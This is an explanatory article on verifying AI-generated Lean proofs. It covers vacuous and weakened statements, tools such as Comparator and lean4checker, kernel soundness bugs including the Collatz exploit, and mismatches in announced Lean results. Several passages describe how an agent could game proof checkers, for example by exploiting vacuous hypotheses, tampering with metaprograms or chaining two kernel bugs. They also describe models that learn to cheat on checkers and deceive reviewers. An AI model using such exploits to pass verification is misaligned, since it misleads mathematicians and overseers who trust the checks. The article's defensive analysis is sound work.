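Mei and Douglas wrote the swap test because of entry 7.13.5 in the DLMF. It concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to z, which appears in the theory of diffraction. C has infinitely many zeros zₙ = xₙ + iyₙ in the first quadrant of the complex plane, where both parts are positive. The DLMF arranges them by increasing absolute value and gives approximations whose leading terms are

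xₙ ≈ λ and yₙ ≈ α/(2λ), where λ = √(4n − 1) and α = (2/π) ln(πλ).

The Lean version described the sequence with four hypotheses:

- Every zₙ is a zero of C.
- Every zₙ lies in the first quadrant.
- The real parts of the zₙ strictly increase.
- Every zero in the first quadrant appears somewhere in the sequence.

This is impossible, though it looks reasonable, especially as the approximate real parts do increase with n. The explanation starts with the zeros for large n, whose real parts grow like 2√n while their imaginary parts shrink towards zero. The hundredth zero is near 20 + 0.07i.

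The function is also symmetric. Substituting t = i·s in the integral gives C(iz) = iC(z), and C also maps the complex conjugate of z to the complex conjugate of C(z). Together these imply that if x + iy is a zero, so is its mirror image in the diagonal, y + ix. So C has a zero near 0.07 + 20i, and others with real parts arbitrarily close to 0.

The fourth hypothesis requires the sequence to include all of these mirrored zeros, and the third requires its first term to have the smallest real part. But that real part is a fixed positive number, and infinitely many mirrored zeros have smaller real parts. No sequence can satisfy all four hypotheses, so the theorem proves nothing about the zeros of C.

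The semantic check had missed this. For one part of it, back-translation, a language model translated the Lean statement into English without seeing its comments, and a second model compared the English with the DLMF and judged the statement faithful. The other methods that Mei and Douglas tried gave the same result. The proof also compiled. It still compiled with `VacQ` as the conclusion, which exposed the contradiction.

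Ordering the zeros by absolute value, as the DLMF does, would not be enough to fix the Lean statement. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a strictly increasing list still couldn't contain both. A correct version would have to cover only the zeros below the diagonal, a convention the DLMF leaves readers to infer.

This success isn't independent evidence for the test, because the test came after a review of the proof had already found the fault. Mei and Douglas's vacuity check flagged none of the 20 statements to which they had deliberately added impossible hypotheses, probably because there were no finished proofs to run the swap on. The back-translation check caught all 20. The two methods seem to complement each other, since language models detected the blatant contradictions and the swap found a subtle one that an agent had already exploited.

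The project has finished proofs for 1,142 entries but has verified the statements of only 641, so at least 501 proved theorems still have unverified statements.

### Trying to prove the opposite

The negation test from FaithformBench also works without planted errors. A typical theorem claims that every object satisfying the hypotheses also satisfies the conclusion. Its negation claims that some object satisfies the hypotheses but not the conclusion, and a prover can look for such an object.

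Lee and colleagues found a false textbook exercise when the prover Aristotle refuted a language model's close translation of it into Lean. The exercise asks for a proof that, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p)^(pⁿ⁻²) does not leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ. Aristotle's counterexample was n = 1 and p = 3. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 1 − 2 is 0, the exponent becomes 3⁰ = 1, and 4 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. The textbook had omitted the condition that n must be at least 2.

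If the kernel accepts a refutation of a Lean statement, the statement is false, though the error may have come from the source rather than the translation. Trying to refute a statement can't reveal that it is vacuous, however, because vacuous statements are true. Nothing satisfies the Fresnel hypotheses, for example, so there is no counterexample for a prover to find. Planting an error in the claim before translating it avoids this problem, because the altered claim should be refutable, while a vacuous translation of it is not.

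Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to definitions. Before agents build on a declaration, other agents search for counter-proofs and for odd objects that it allows but should exclude. If they find either, the declaration goes back for repair. The early checks missed an error in one rule for introducing "for all", which lacked a side condition that the textbook had put at the very end of a long definition. Agents later failed repeatedly to prove a theorem about the rule, and they couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the problem to the missing condition.

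### Exactly one placeholder

Hirtz and colleagues require a drafted statement to contain only one placeholder, the `sorry` in place of its proof. Their script removes comments and quoted text, counts `sorry`, `admit` and similar commands, and disqualifies any draft with more than one. A second placeholder could stand in for an unfinished definition, which leaves the theorem without a definite meaning, or for the proof of a helper lemma that assumes the hard part of the problem. On 300 competition problems, between 0.5% and 2.3% of drafts from the five methods they audited broke the rule.

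The rule is easy to enforce, but it conflicts with a legitimate way of stating problems that ask for an answer. For example, a problem might ask for all real numbers x with x² − 4 = 0. A translator can write the answer into the theorem, but has to know it first. When Hirtz and colleagues withheld the solutions, models that translated in one go put a guessed answer into more than 70% of their statements. The translator can also leave the answer as a definition with a `sorry` body for the prover to fill in. PutnamBench does this, and so do Lee and colleagues, but it creates two placeholders, one for the answer and one for the proof. Hirtz and colleagues reject this approach because most provers are not allowed to edit anything outside the proof.

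Their own choice is to state that an answer exists, which needs only one placeholder. But an existence claim can be empty in a way that no placeholder count will detect:

```lean
theorem roots : ∃ S : Set ℝ, ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ x^2 - 4 = 0 :=
  ⟨{x | x^2 - 4 = 0}, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

If a problem asks for the solutions of x² − 4 = 0, an agent can give the "answer" as the set of all x with x² − 4 = 0, which only restates the question. Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. If the statement is "such a number exists or it doesn't", one line of classical logic proves it without determining whether the number exists.

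Hirtz and colleagues propose asking for a list instead of a set, so that the prover has to write out the answers, such as [2, −2]. This works only when there are finitely many answers. Their templates for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions also need the harness to reject non-constructive definitions, which could otherwise allow the same trick. Requiring the model to fill in a definition isn't enough by itself either. Lee and colleagues point out that a model asked for the order of each element of a group could define its answer as "the order of the element", which makes the proof immediate. They use a separate script to check that submitted answers have the required form.

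### A weakened Goldbach conjecture

In December 2026 Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misleading theorem that is harder to catch. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis kept the ordinary definitions of primes and addition but replaced the equation p + q = n with the condition that p + q minus n is zero. Written out in Lean, the idea looks like this:

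```lean
theorem goldbach_like (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The two conditions are equivalent for integers. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, as in the exercise that Aristotle refuted, so the new condition requires only that p + q be at most n. The primes p = q = 3 satisfy it for every n ≥ 6.

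Karazoupis submitted the theorem to Comparator Live, an online version of the tool that Buzzard ran on Fermat's Last Theorem. All six of its kernel checks accepted the proof, which used no placeholders and no added axioms. This result was correct, because the theorem is true as written. Karazoupis then tested the pair (3, 3) against the equation that readers would expect, for 999,998 even numbers. It failed for all of them except n = 6.

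A single constructed example can't show how often this happens by accident, and Karazoupis doesn't suggest that it casts doubt on the kernels or on Goldbach's conjecture. It is still useful for checking the tests, which would probably all miss it. `rfl` and `simp` are unlikely to find the primes. The proof uses its conclusion, so it fails when `VacQ` replaces the conclusion. The negation is false, so no prover can establish it, and a draft of the statement would have exactly one placeholder. The theorem isn't strictly vacuous, because it states something about primes, but it states far less than a reader would think. This puts it close to statements that are substantial but differ from the published result.

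A planted error exposes the empty statement. Changing "even" to "odd" in Goldbach's conjecture makes it false, because two odd primes always have an even sum. But the Lean proof still compiles after the same change, because it never used the assumption that n is even.

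## Checking one proof, from a clean build to independent kernels

Lean's manual describes four checks for a finished proof, each requiring less trust than the one before. The developers reserve the last for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards, and unaligned AI.

### A clean build

The first check needs only the source file and its imports. The user builds the file and looks for errors and warnings. The blue double check mark in the editor gives the same assurance. This check catches unfinished goals, a `sorry` in the theorem's own proof, and accidental bugs in tactics. It takes no extra work, because the author has to build the file anyway.

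The user still has to trust the people who wrote the imported libraries, and also has to trust the notation. Rute posted a two-line example that locally changes the operation behind the plus sign. The theorem that follows is true of the new operation, but Lean displays it as an equation that is false in ordinary arithmetic. The example builds successfully and also passes the next two checks.

### The axiom footprint

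The second check is the command `#print axioms`, which finds admitted lemmas and custom axioms that the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. It takes one line of code, but it runs in the same Lean session as the proof, so it's only as reliable as that session.

A Lean file is also a program, and it can contain metaprograms, which run during the build and can define new notation, tactics and commands. Mathematicians rely on metaprograms, and they make up much of Lean's automation. But a metaprogram can also write to the disk, change what a keyword does, or add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel.

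The command can also have bugs, like the one in Lean 4.19.0 that hid some uses of `sorry`. When Wieser (2025), in *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, asked for a checker that forbids nonstandard axioms, the developer of SafeVerify replied that SafeVerify already did this. Thomas Zhu pointed out that SafeVerify collected axioms with the same function that had just failed, so it would have returned the same empty list. Running a second tool adds less protection if it shares the faulty code with the first.

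### Replay with lean4checker

When Lean builds a file, it stores the resulting definitions and proofs in a compiled `.olean` file. The third check, lean4checker, reads these stored declarations and passes them through the kernel again in a new process. With the `--fresh` option, it also checks the imports. Otherwise, the user can tell it to check some modules and assume the rest are correct.

Replay catches a theorem that reached the compiled file without passing the kernel's check. This can happen because of a bug in how Lean tracks proofs it checks in parallel, or because a metaprogram inserted the theorem directly.

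However, it has no list of permitted axioms and treats `sorryAx` like any other axiom, so a proof with a placeholder replays without an error. It also doesn't check whether the intended theorem is present, which is why it passed the files from 2025 in which the theorem was missing.

The lean4checker tool also does not validate the format of the compiled file, so an attacker could craft a file that misleads it. By the time it runs, the build has already executed whatever code the proof contained. Lean's developers recommend running lean4checker routinely in automated builds, where it catches bugs and deters simple attacks. James Hanson said in a forum discussion that it's really only good for catching basic tampering.

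The processor time needed for a recheck depends on how much it covers. A full check of Mathlib with the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time, according to the Kernel Arena, a public site where Lean's developers test and time different kernels.

### Comparator, step by step

All three checks leave open whether the file proves the theorem that somebody asked for. Comparator, the fourth, answers this by comparing two files. A trusted person writes the challenge file, which holds the exact statement with a placeholder for its proof:

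```lean
theorem consecutive_even (m n : Nat) (h : m = n + 1) :
    ∃ k, n * m = 2 * k := by
  sorry
```

The solution file states the same theorem and proves it. A short configuration file names the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, it then takes these steps:

1. **Build the challenge.** Lean compiles the challenge file in a sandbox, which restricts where the build can write on the disk.
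2. **Export it.** A separate program, lean4export, turns the compiled file into a plain list of declarations, again in a sandbox.
3. **Build and export the solution in the same way.** Any metaprograms in the submission run here, inside the sandbox.
4. **Match the statements.** Each named theorem must have the same statement in both lists. Every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions, must match too.
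5. **Check the axioms.** The proofs may use only the permitted ones.
6. **Replay the solution.** Comparator passes the exported declarations through Lean's kernel. If the user has switched on the option, it also passes them through nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

The export step is an important part of the defence. A program that loads an `.olean` file maps it straight into memory and follows its pointers, so a crafted file could take over the program. Henrik Böving, who developed Comparator at the Lean FRO (the organisation behind Lean), explained to Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, that an attacker who takes over the exporter can only send declarations to Comparator, which then checks them. An attacker who took over Comparator itself could make it print "accept".

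The earlier versions of `consecutive_even` show what each step catches. The version that cites the admitted lemma `product_even` fails at step 5 because `sorryAx` isn't on the list of allowed axioms, and a version with a custom axiom fails there for the same reason. The version that takes the missing fact as a hypothesis fails at step 4 because its statement no longer matches the challenge. A version that changes the operation behind the multiplication sign would also fail at step 4. If the theorem is missing from the compiled file, step 4 has no statement to compare with the challenge. None of these checks requires anyone to read the proof.

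Comparator matches statements syntactically, so it rejects even a harmless rewording. This inconveniences the person submitting the proof, but it errs on the safe side.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build configuration are trustworthy, the sandbox is secure, and at least one of the kernels is correct. According to Reservoir, the solution must also not have been compiled on the same machine beforehand, because the build could have altered the challenge. An agent project can easily break this condition. If the agent has been building its files in the directory where Comparator later runs, the final check starts from files the agent could have changed. The sandboxing program, landrun, also has a known vulnerability on Linux versions before 7.1, which the recommended command blocks with an extra restriction.

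Böving reported that checking a recent proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on one core, with Mathlib already built. The run probably rechecked only the parts of Mathlib that the proof used. Böving said it rechecked all of Mathlib, but the Arena's timing for the same kernel makes that implausible.

Twenty seconds is fine for a final check but slow for training a model, where expensive processors sit idle until the checker finishes each batch of proofs. Böving guessed that training would need an answer in about a second. He still refused to add a fast mode, because "passed Comparator" could then mean several different things. Rute accepted that the official tool should be strict, but warned that training with a weaker one would teach models to exploit Lean's front end without anyone noticing.

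### SafeVerify and verify_proof

Two other tools, SafeVerify and verify_proof, compare a proof with a separately stated theorem, but both require more trust than Comparator does. SafeVerify is the older of the two. Axiom Math, a company that builds an automated prover, offers verify_proof as a web service.

| | Comparator | SafeVerify | verify_proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Challenge and solution source files | Two compiled files | A statement and a proof, sent as text |
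| Where the submitted code runs | In a sandbox | Wherever the user compiled it | In a Lean session that the tool trusts |
| Kernel replay | The exported solution, including what it uses from its imports | The file's own contents, but not its imports | Relies on the original session |
| Statement match | Exact | Same name, kind and type | Equal after unfolding definitions, by default |
| Second kernel | nanoda, if switched on | No | No |

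According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool doesn't guard against code that tampers with the disk during compilation, so users may want to compile in a sandbox first. It also can't easily detect certain keywords that attach separate compiled code to a definition, because these are hard to see in an `.olean` file.

Its treatment of unfinished definitions has a subtler gap. If the target file leaves a function f as a stub, the submission may fill it in, as intended. But if a complete function g calls f, then g also depends on `sorry`, so the submission may replace the body of g too. A project owner who wants g to stay fixed has to restructure the file.

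SafeVerify has still been useful because it has versions for old releases of Lean, which people need to check the published proofs by the DeepSeek, Kimina and Seed Prover models.

The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify_proof* says that the tool trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle many requests, and that "a sufficiently creative adversary" could use metaprogramming to get an invalid proof accepted. The company doesn't expect to fix this, and directs users with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation. By default, the service ignores the submission's import lines and uses an environment it has already loaded. In a sample response in the documentation, a one-line theorem took 160 milliseconds.

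The `permitted_sorries` setting matters more for measuring progress. It lets the user list helper lemmas that may contain placeholders, and the tool then ignores errors and forbidden axioms inside them. This is useful in the middle of a project, but a positive result with the setting on may show only that the theorem follows from unproved lemmas. Anyone who reports the result therefore needs to report the setting too.

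Comparator and verify_proof can also handle problems that ask for an answer, where the challenge leaves a definition for the submission to fill in. Neither tool can detect whether the answer merely restates the question, so according to Reservoir, a person or another program must always inspect these answers.

### Native evaluation

Some proofs require a long calculation, such as testing every number up to a million. The kernel can do the calculation itself by unfolding definitions one step at a time. This is slow, but any other kernel can repeat it. With native evaluation, which the tactic `native_decide` uses, Lean instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom.

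An external checker can't verify such a proof because it doesn't have Lean's compiler, and the proof only asserts that a computation returned "true", without deriving the answer. Comparator rejects the assertion if the user allows only the standard axioms, but accepts it unchecked if the user also permits the extra axiom. SafeVerify rejects these proofs too, and its developer suggests a companion tool that tries to replace the native steps with explicit proofs.

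The extra trust this requires depends on the code that runs. Lean's developers consider native evaluation generally trustworthy inside a vetted tactic such as `bv_decide`, which solves problems about fixed-length strings of bits. General use requires much more trust because a library can supply fast compiled code for a function whose logical definition is slow, and Lean doesn't prove that the two always agree. If they disagree on even one input, native evaluation can prove a false statement.

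*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports a case of this kind. The security company Trail of Bits, where Ilunga works, was using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. The company found that the compiled version of a low-level string function gave a different result from its logical definition on an extreme input. Ordinary evaluation proved one result and native evaluation proved the other, and from that contradiction the company derived a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that showed blue check marks.

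The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. Ilunga stresses that the fault was not in the kernel. The false theorem's footprint also showed the problem, because it listed a native-evaluation axiom after the three standard ones.

The name of that axiom has changed. Up to version 4.28.0, `#print axioms` reported `Lean.trustCompiler` for every use of native evaluation. Since 4.29.0, `native_decide` and `bv_decide` have added a separate axiom for each computation, with a name based on the theorem's. A script that looks only for the old name will miss the new axioms, but one that permits only the three standard axioms will reject both kinds. Allowing the new names by pattern is also risky because, as Axiom Math warns, an adversary could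 give a malicious axiom a matching name.

### Lists of banned words

Many harnesses also search the source for forbidden words. In 2026, a scan for `sorry` apparently accepted placeholders that `apply?` had inserted, and the axiom footprint then exposed them. A longer list of forbidden words would still miss any trick its author hadn't thought of.

Hatfield (2026) described a more careful attempt in *zero-trust AI benchmark*. The benchmark used 297 formal statements of unsolved conjectures from Google DeepMind's collection. It treated every Lean warning as an error, banned 19 words and ran `#print axioms`. Other Lean users objected to the name "zero trust" because a submission could still change the meaning of a definition or tamper with Lean's records. They recommended Comparator, which Hatfield hadn't heard of.

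By then the benchmark had accepted one proof, in which Gemini 3 Flash took 178 seconds to apparently solve an open problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the formal statement was only a trivial upper bound already in the literature, which somebody had wrongly tagged as open. The mistake was in the tag, not in the word list or the axiom check, and Comparator would have accepted a valid proof of the same statement. Hatfield withdrew the claim and promised to add Comparator to the next version.

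Checking the source against a word list is still useful alongside the stronger checks. SafeVerify's developer recommends it for catching keywords that don't appear in compiled files, and it takes almost no compute.

More recent benchmarks mostly rely on Comparator to judge proofs. Math Inc, which builds AI systems for formalisation, requires it for every proof in its collection of theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. According to Reservoir's *FormalQualBench*, the solver uses a copy of the problem file as the challenge, writes the proof in another file, and runs Comparator, with no list of words involved.

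The sample settings could be stricter, though. They turn nanoda off and use the version of Comparator for Lean 4.28.0, which predates the kernel fixes of July 2026. That seems reasonable for the benchmark's purpose of comparing agent designs, but anyone relying on one of the proofs should check it again with current software and a second kernel.

The lean-eval leaderboard also verifies entries automatically with Comparator. Outside participants submit solutions to hard problems, most of which have known proofs. Lean requires only that a solution be correct and pass, not that it be readable or reusable. In September 2026, Axiom Math's prover ranked first in Lean's table, with 264 problems solved. The statements come from the benchmark and people review them before adding them, so a solver can't raise its score by choosing easy lemmas or weakening a theorem.

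### When the kernel is wrong

All these checks depend on a kernel, and kernels have bugs. A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and one such bug is enough to "prove" any theorem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the most prominent recent case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants as well.

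That case began on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The disproof, which Kumar had produced with AI help, contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the fault in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault concerned nested inductive types, which are data types defined in terms of themselves through another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. In some cases an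 argument dropped out of the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it, so an invalid argument could pass.

An ordinary definition could not have triggered this fault, because Lean's front end checks the argument first. The submission had to use a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura attributes the fault to Lean's implementation, not its underlying theory.

*Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) acknowledges that Comparator didn't stop the attack either. The invalid definition was part of the exported proof, so it didn't need to escape the sandbox, and the same kernel accepted it again during replay.

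The sandbox and export do protect against a bug from the previous week, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting it requires malicious code that runs in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the submitted code and the final kernel check in separate processes, so the bug didn't affect it.

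Lean's developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists 12 changes, including the fixes for both July bugs. It describes five as fixing soundness problems and a sixth as fixing a possible one. Only two of the problems affected people who used Comparator with Lean's kernel alone. The other six changes mostly make the kernel check more of its own assumptions.

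### What several kernels buy

The Collatz file passed nanoda's check because of a second, unrelated bug. Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel missed, but it failed to check a type name in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. In the file, the argument that Lean's kernel missed contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

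Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

Lean's manual says that Comparator with external checkers relies on the assumption that no bug affects all the checkers at once. The Collatz file shows that ruling out a shared bug is not enough, because a single file can defeat the check by exploiting a different bug in each kernel.

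How much a second kernel helps therefore depends on how the false proof came about. If each of two kernels would accept one accidentally invalid proof in a million, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. But an agent that searches for weaknesses can look for a bug in the first kernel, then one in the second, and then find a way to combine them. The second kernel makes this harder, but it adds to the effort of finding bugs rather than multiplying it.

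De Moura still concludes that independent kernels work, because the attack needed two distinct bugs. That conclusion is fair, since an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file even while Lean's own bug was unknown. He advises keeping both kernels up to date.

The kernels must also actually be independent. The verified-kernel project lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. Checking a proof with several kernels adds little assurance over checking it with one if they all derive from the same source.

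In late November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena listed 36 kernels, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, and ran them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none, but nine others accepted at least one. A good score gives only limited reassurance, because the suite can't test for bugs that nobody has thought of.

Lean (2026) presents disagreement between kernels as a way to expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Disagreement is a useful warning, but some disagreements are harmless. For example, the Arena has 30 corner cases where a kernel is allowed to either accept or reject.

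Computing time and effort are no longer strong reasons to use only one kernel. Nanoda rechecks Mathlib in 16.0 minutes of processor time, about half the official kernel's time, and the fastest entry takes 63 seconds and makes no mistakes on the suite. Comparator has already exported the proof by this stage, so it can pass the same file to another kernel with little extra work.

### A bet on the reviewers

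Even if a false proof passes the kernels, somebody may still notice that it looks wrong. Two people who work with formal methods disagree about how long this would take, and have bet $256 on it. One of them predicts that, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed. The bet also requires that at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss the proof on the community's forum and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement would count as a flaw.

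The bettor who expects this has a background in security and about eight years' experience with formal methods. AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can grade the results. Training of this kind has repeatedly produced models that cheat, so some will probably learn to exploit the checker. A model that can defeat both the kernel and the systems monitoring it may also be able to write code that deceives human readers. In security, attackers have often found routes that defenders had assumed did not exist.

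The other bettor, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, accepts most of this, including that more soundness bugs will turn up and that models will try to use them. But they doubt that an exploit could stay hidden for two days once experts are looking. Attacks on Lean tend to be brittle and to need unusual commands that stand out in the source. For example, Lean immediately rejects the invalid definition from the Collatz file when it is written as ordinary source code. Reviewers can also safely load the exported proof into a new session and write their own tests, because the export contains data and no executable code.

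The second argument is convincing for a short proof of a famous result. Anyone who claims to have settled the Collatz conjecture can expect close inspection, and reviewers soon found the problem in Kumar's file. But the argument gets weaker as proofs get longer, and this bettor worries about a small exploit inside a package of perhaps 100 million lines. The bettor also admits having thought less about errors in the trusted statement.

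The bet does not cover the more ordinary risk that a long agent run will produce an obscure false lemma that experts never discuss. Automatic tests like those the second bettor describes would help only if the harness ran them on every proof, whether or not anyone was suspicious.

### Which check catches which flaw

The table treats each check on its own. It assumes that the user permits only the three standard axioms and that a trusted person wrote the challenge file.

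| Flaw | Clean build | Axiom footprint | lean4checker | Comparator, Lean's kernel only | Comparator with nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the theorem's own proof | Found | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Admitted lemma in an imported library | Missed | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Custom axiom | Missed | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Theorem missing from Lean's output | Missed | Found, if the script insists on a list of axioms | Missed | Found | Found |
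| Theorem added without a kernel check | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Extra hypothesis or altered notation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| Wrong answer from native evaluation | Missed | Extra axiom listed | Cannot check | Rejected because of the axiom | Rejected because of the axiom |
| Code that attacks the machine during the build | Missed | Missed | Missed | Contained, if the sandbox holds | Contained, if the sandbox holds |
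| Kernel bug that survives export | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found, unless the file also exploits a bug in nanoda |
| Challenge file that states the wrong theorem | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

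## Checking that the theorem proved is the theorem announced

Comparator can confirm that a proof matches its challenge file, but a person still has to check that the challenge file states the announced theorem. If the file doesn't, a count can be too high even though the proof is sound and the formal theorem has real content. The formal theorem may be only a special case of the announced one, a step toward it, or a different claim altogether.

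It is easy to miss that a formal statement covers only a special case of the original problem. One problem in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a vector space over F, which Axler defines earlier in the book as either the real or the complex numbers. The Lean version in the benchmark ProofNet covered only the complex numbers, so a prover that solved it got credit for the whole problem. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had curated ProofNet and that other experts found the omission when they compiled a corrected edition.

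Sometimes a formal theorem settles a famous question but covers less than the papers it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on exotic four-spheres, spaces with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The papers also contain broader results that this theorem does not cover, including that there are infinitely many such spaces, so the six papers should not all be counted as Lean-checked.

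### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed

Kevin Buzzard shows how much one detail can matter in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret the claim in its title. He poses four questions to ask about a Lean repository, particularly one that an AI wrote. He starts with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and only then asks whether the code compiles. His example is a definition equivalent to this one:

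```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

This statement is false, but easy to mistake for Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is about positive numbers, whereas Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code compiles because Lean only checks that the statement is well formed. No proof of it will compile unless Lean has a bug.

This mistake can waste an agent's time, but it can't add a theorem to the count. The same slip has the opposite effect in a claim that something exists:

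```lean
theorem fermat_is_false :
    ∃ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k ∧ x ^ k + y ^ k = z ^ k :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

Allowing zero makes a "for all" statement harder to prove, because there are more cases to cover, but makes a "there exists" statement easier, because there are more candidates. Disproofs by counterexample are existence claims, so a definition that lets in too many objects can make it too easy for an agent to succeed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's large release of October 2026 have counterexamples as their answers.

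Buzzard's second question can be hard to answer for a very large project. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile the code in a sandbox on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

A related item on the checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* is whether the build includes the file with the main theorem. If the project's root file doesn't import that file, directly or through other files, a normal build can succeed without checking the proof. The checklist also warns against trusting a theorem's name, since anyone can write a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it.

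### The count of OpenAI's results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, with Lean code for some of them (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, about 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. Some of the code proves intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some formalisations were complete.

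Buzzard's example is paper 194, on Lech's conjecture, a commutative algebra question open since 1960. The paper's main result is the full conjecture, with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. The headline theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement in its own right. The Lean file is in a folder of challenges for Comparator, so a successful Comparator run would confirm the corollary but not the conjecture. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted Buzzard's passage and believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

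Buzzard also writes that around 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, not 290. He doesn't explain the difference, but 325 counts papers and 290 counts theorems. Some papers probably share a theorem and its Lean code, since OpenAI grouped its papers into 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. With 325 as the denominator, the 38 would still be about 12%.

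Stricter counts are much lower. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 problems, or about 156, have a complete Lean certificate. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives 162 papers, a figure close enough to 156 that it may also be a count of problems. "Checked in Lean" can therefore mean anything from 156 to 325 items in the same release, depending on what one counts and whether partial code is enough.

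Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. In November Buzzard wrote that people had still not answered all his questions for many of the papers. He had no reason to expect failures and thought people just hadn't done the tests yet.

Authors can make this checking much easier. AI agents produced the proofs and Lean code for the mathematics paper *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026). A file in its repository gives the Lean declarations for every numbered statement and proof step, so readers don't have to guess which theorem the code is supposed to match. The file also lists where the formal version differs in form, for example by using explicit constants where the text has O-notation. The paper identifies which cited results the Lean code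 leaves unproved and takes as hypotheses. The human author checked the main definitions and statements, though readers can still disagree with the author's judgment.

### How much there is to read

To know what a formal proof proves, a reader needs to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, down to a library they trust, because the kernel checks the proof itself. The amount of reading has little to do with the length of the proof, as the examples in Buzzard's post show.

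| Theorem | Size of the code | What someone has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, proved by Anthropic's agents | 13 million lines | A short statement about natural numbers |
| Classification of finite simple groups, proved by Axiom Math's system | Over 250,000 lines imported by the file with the statement | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture, statement only | Over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib | Many thousands of lines |

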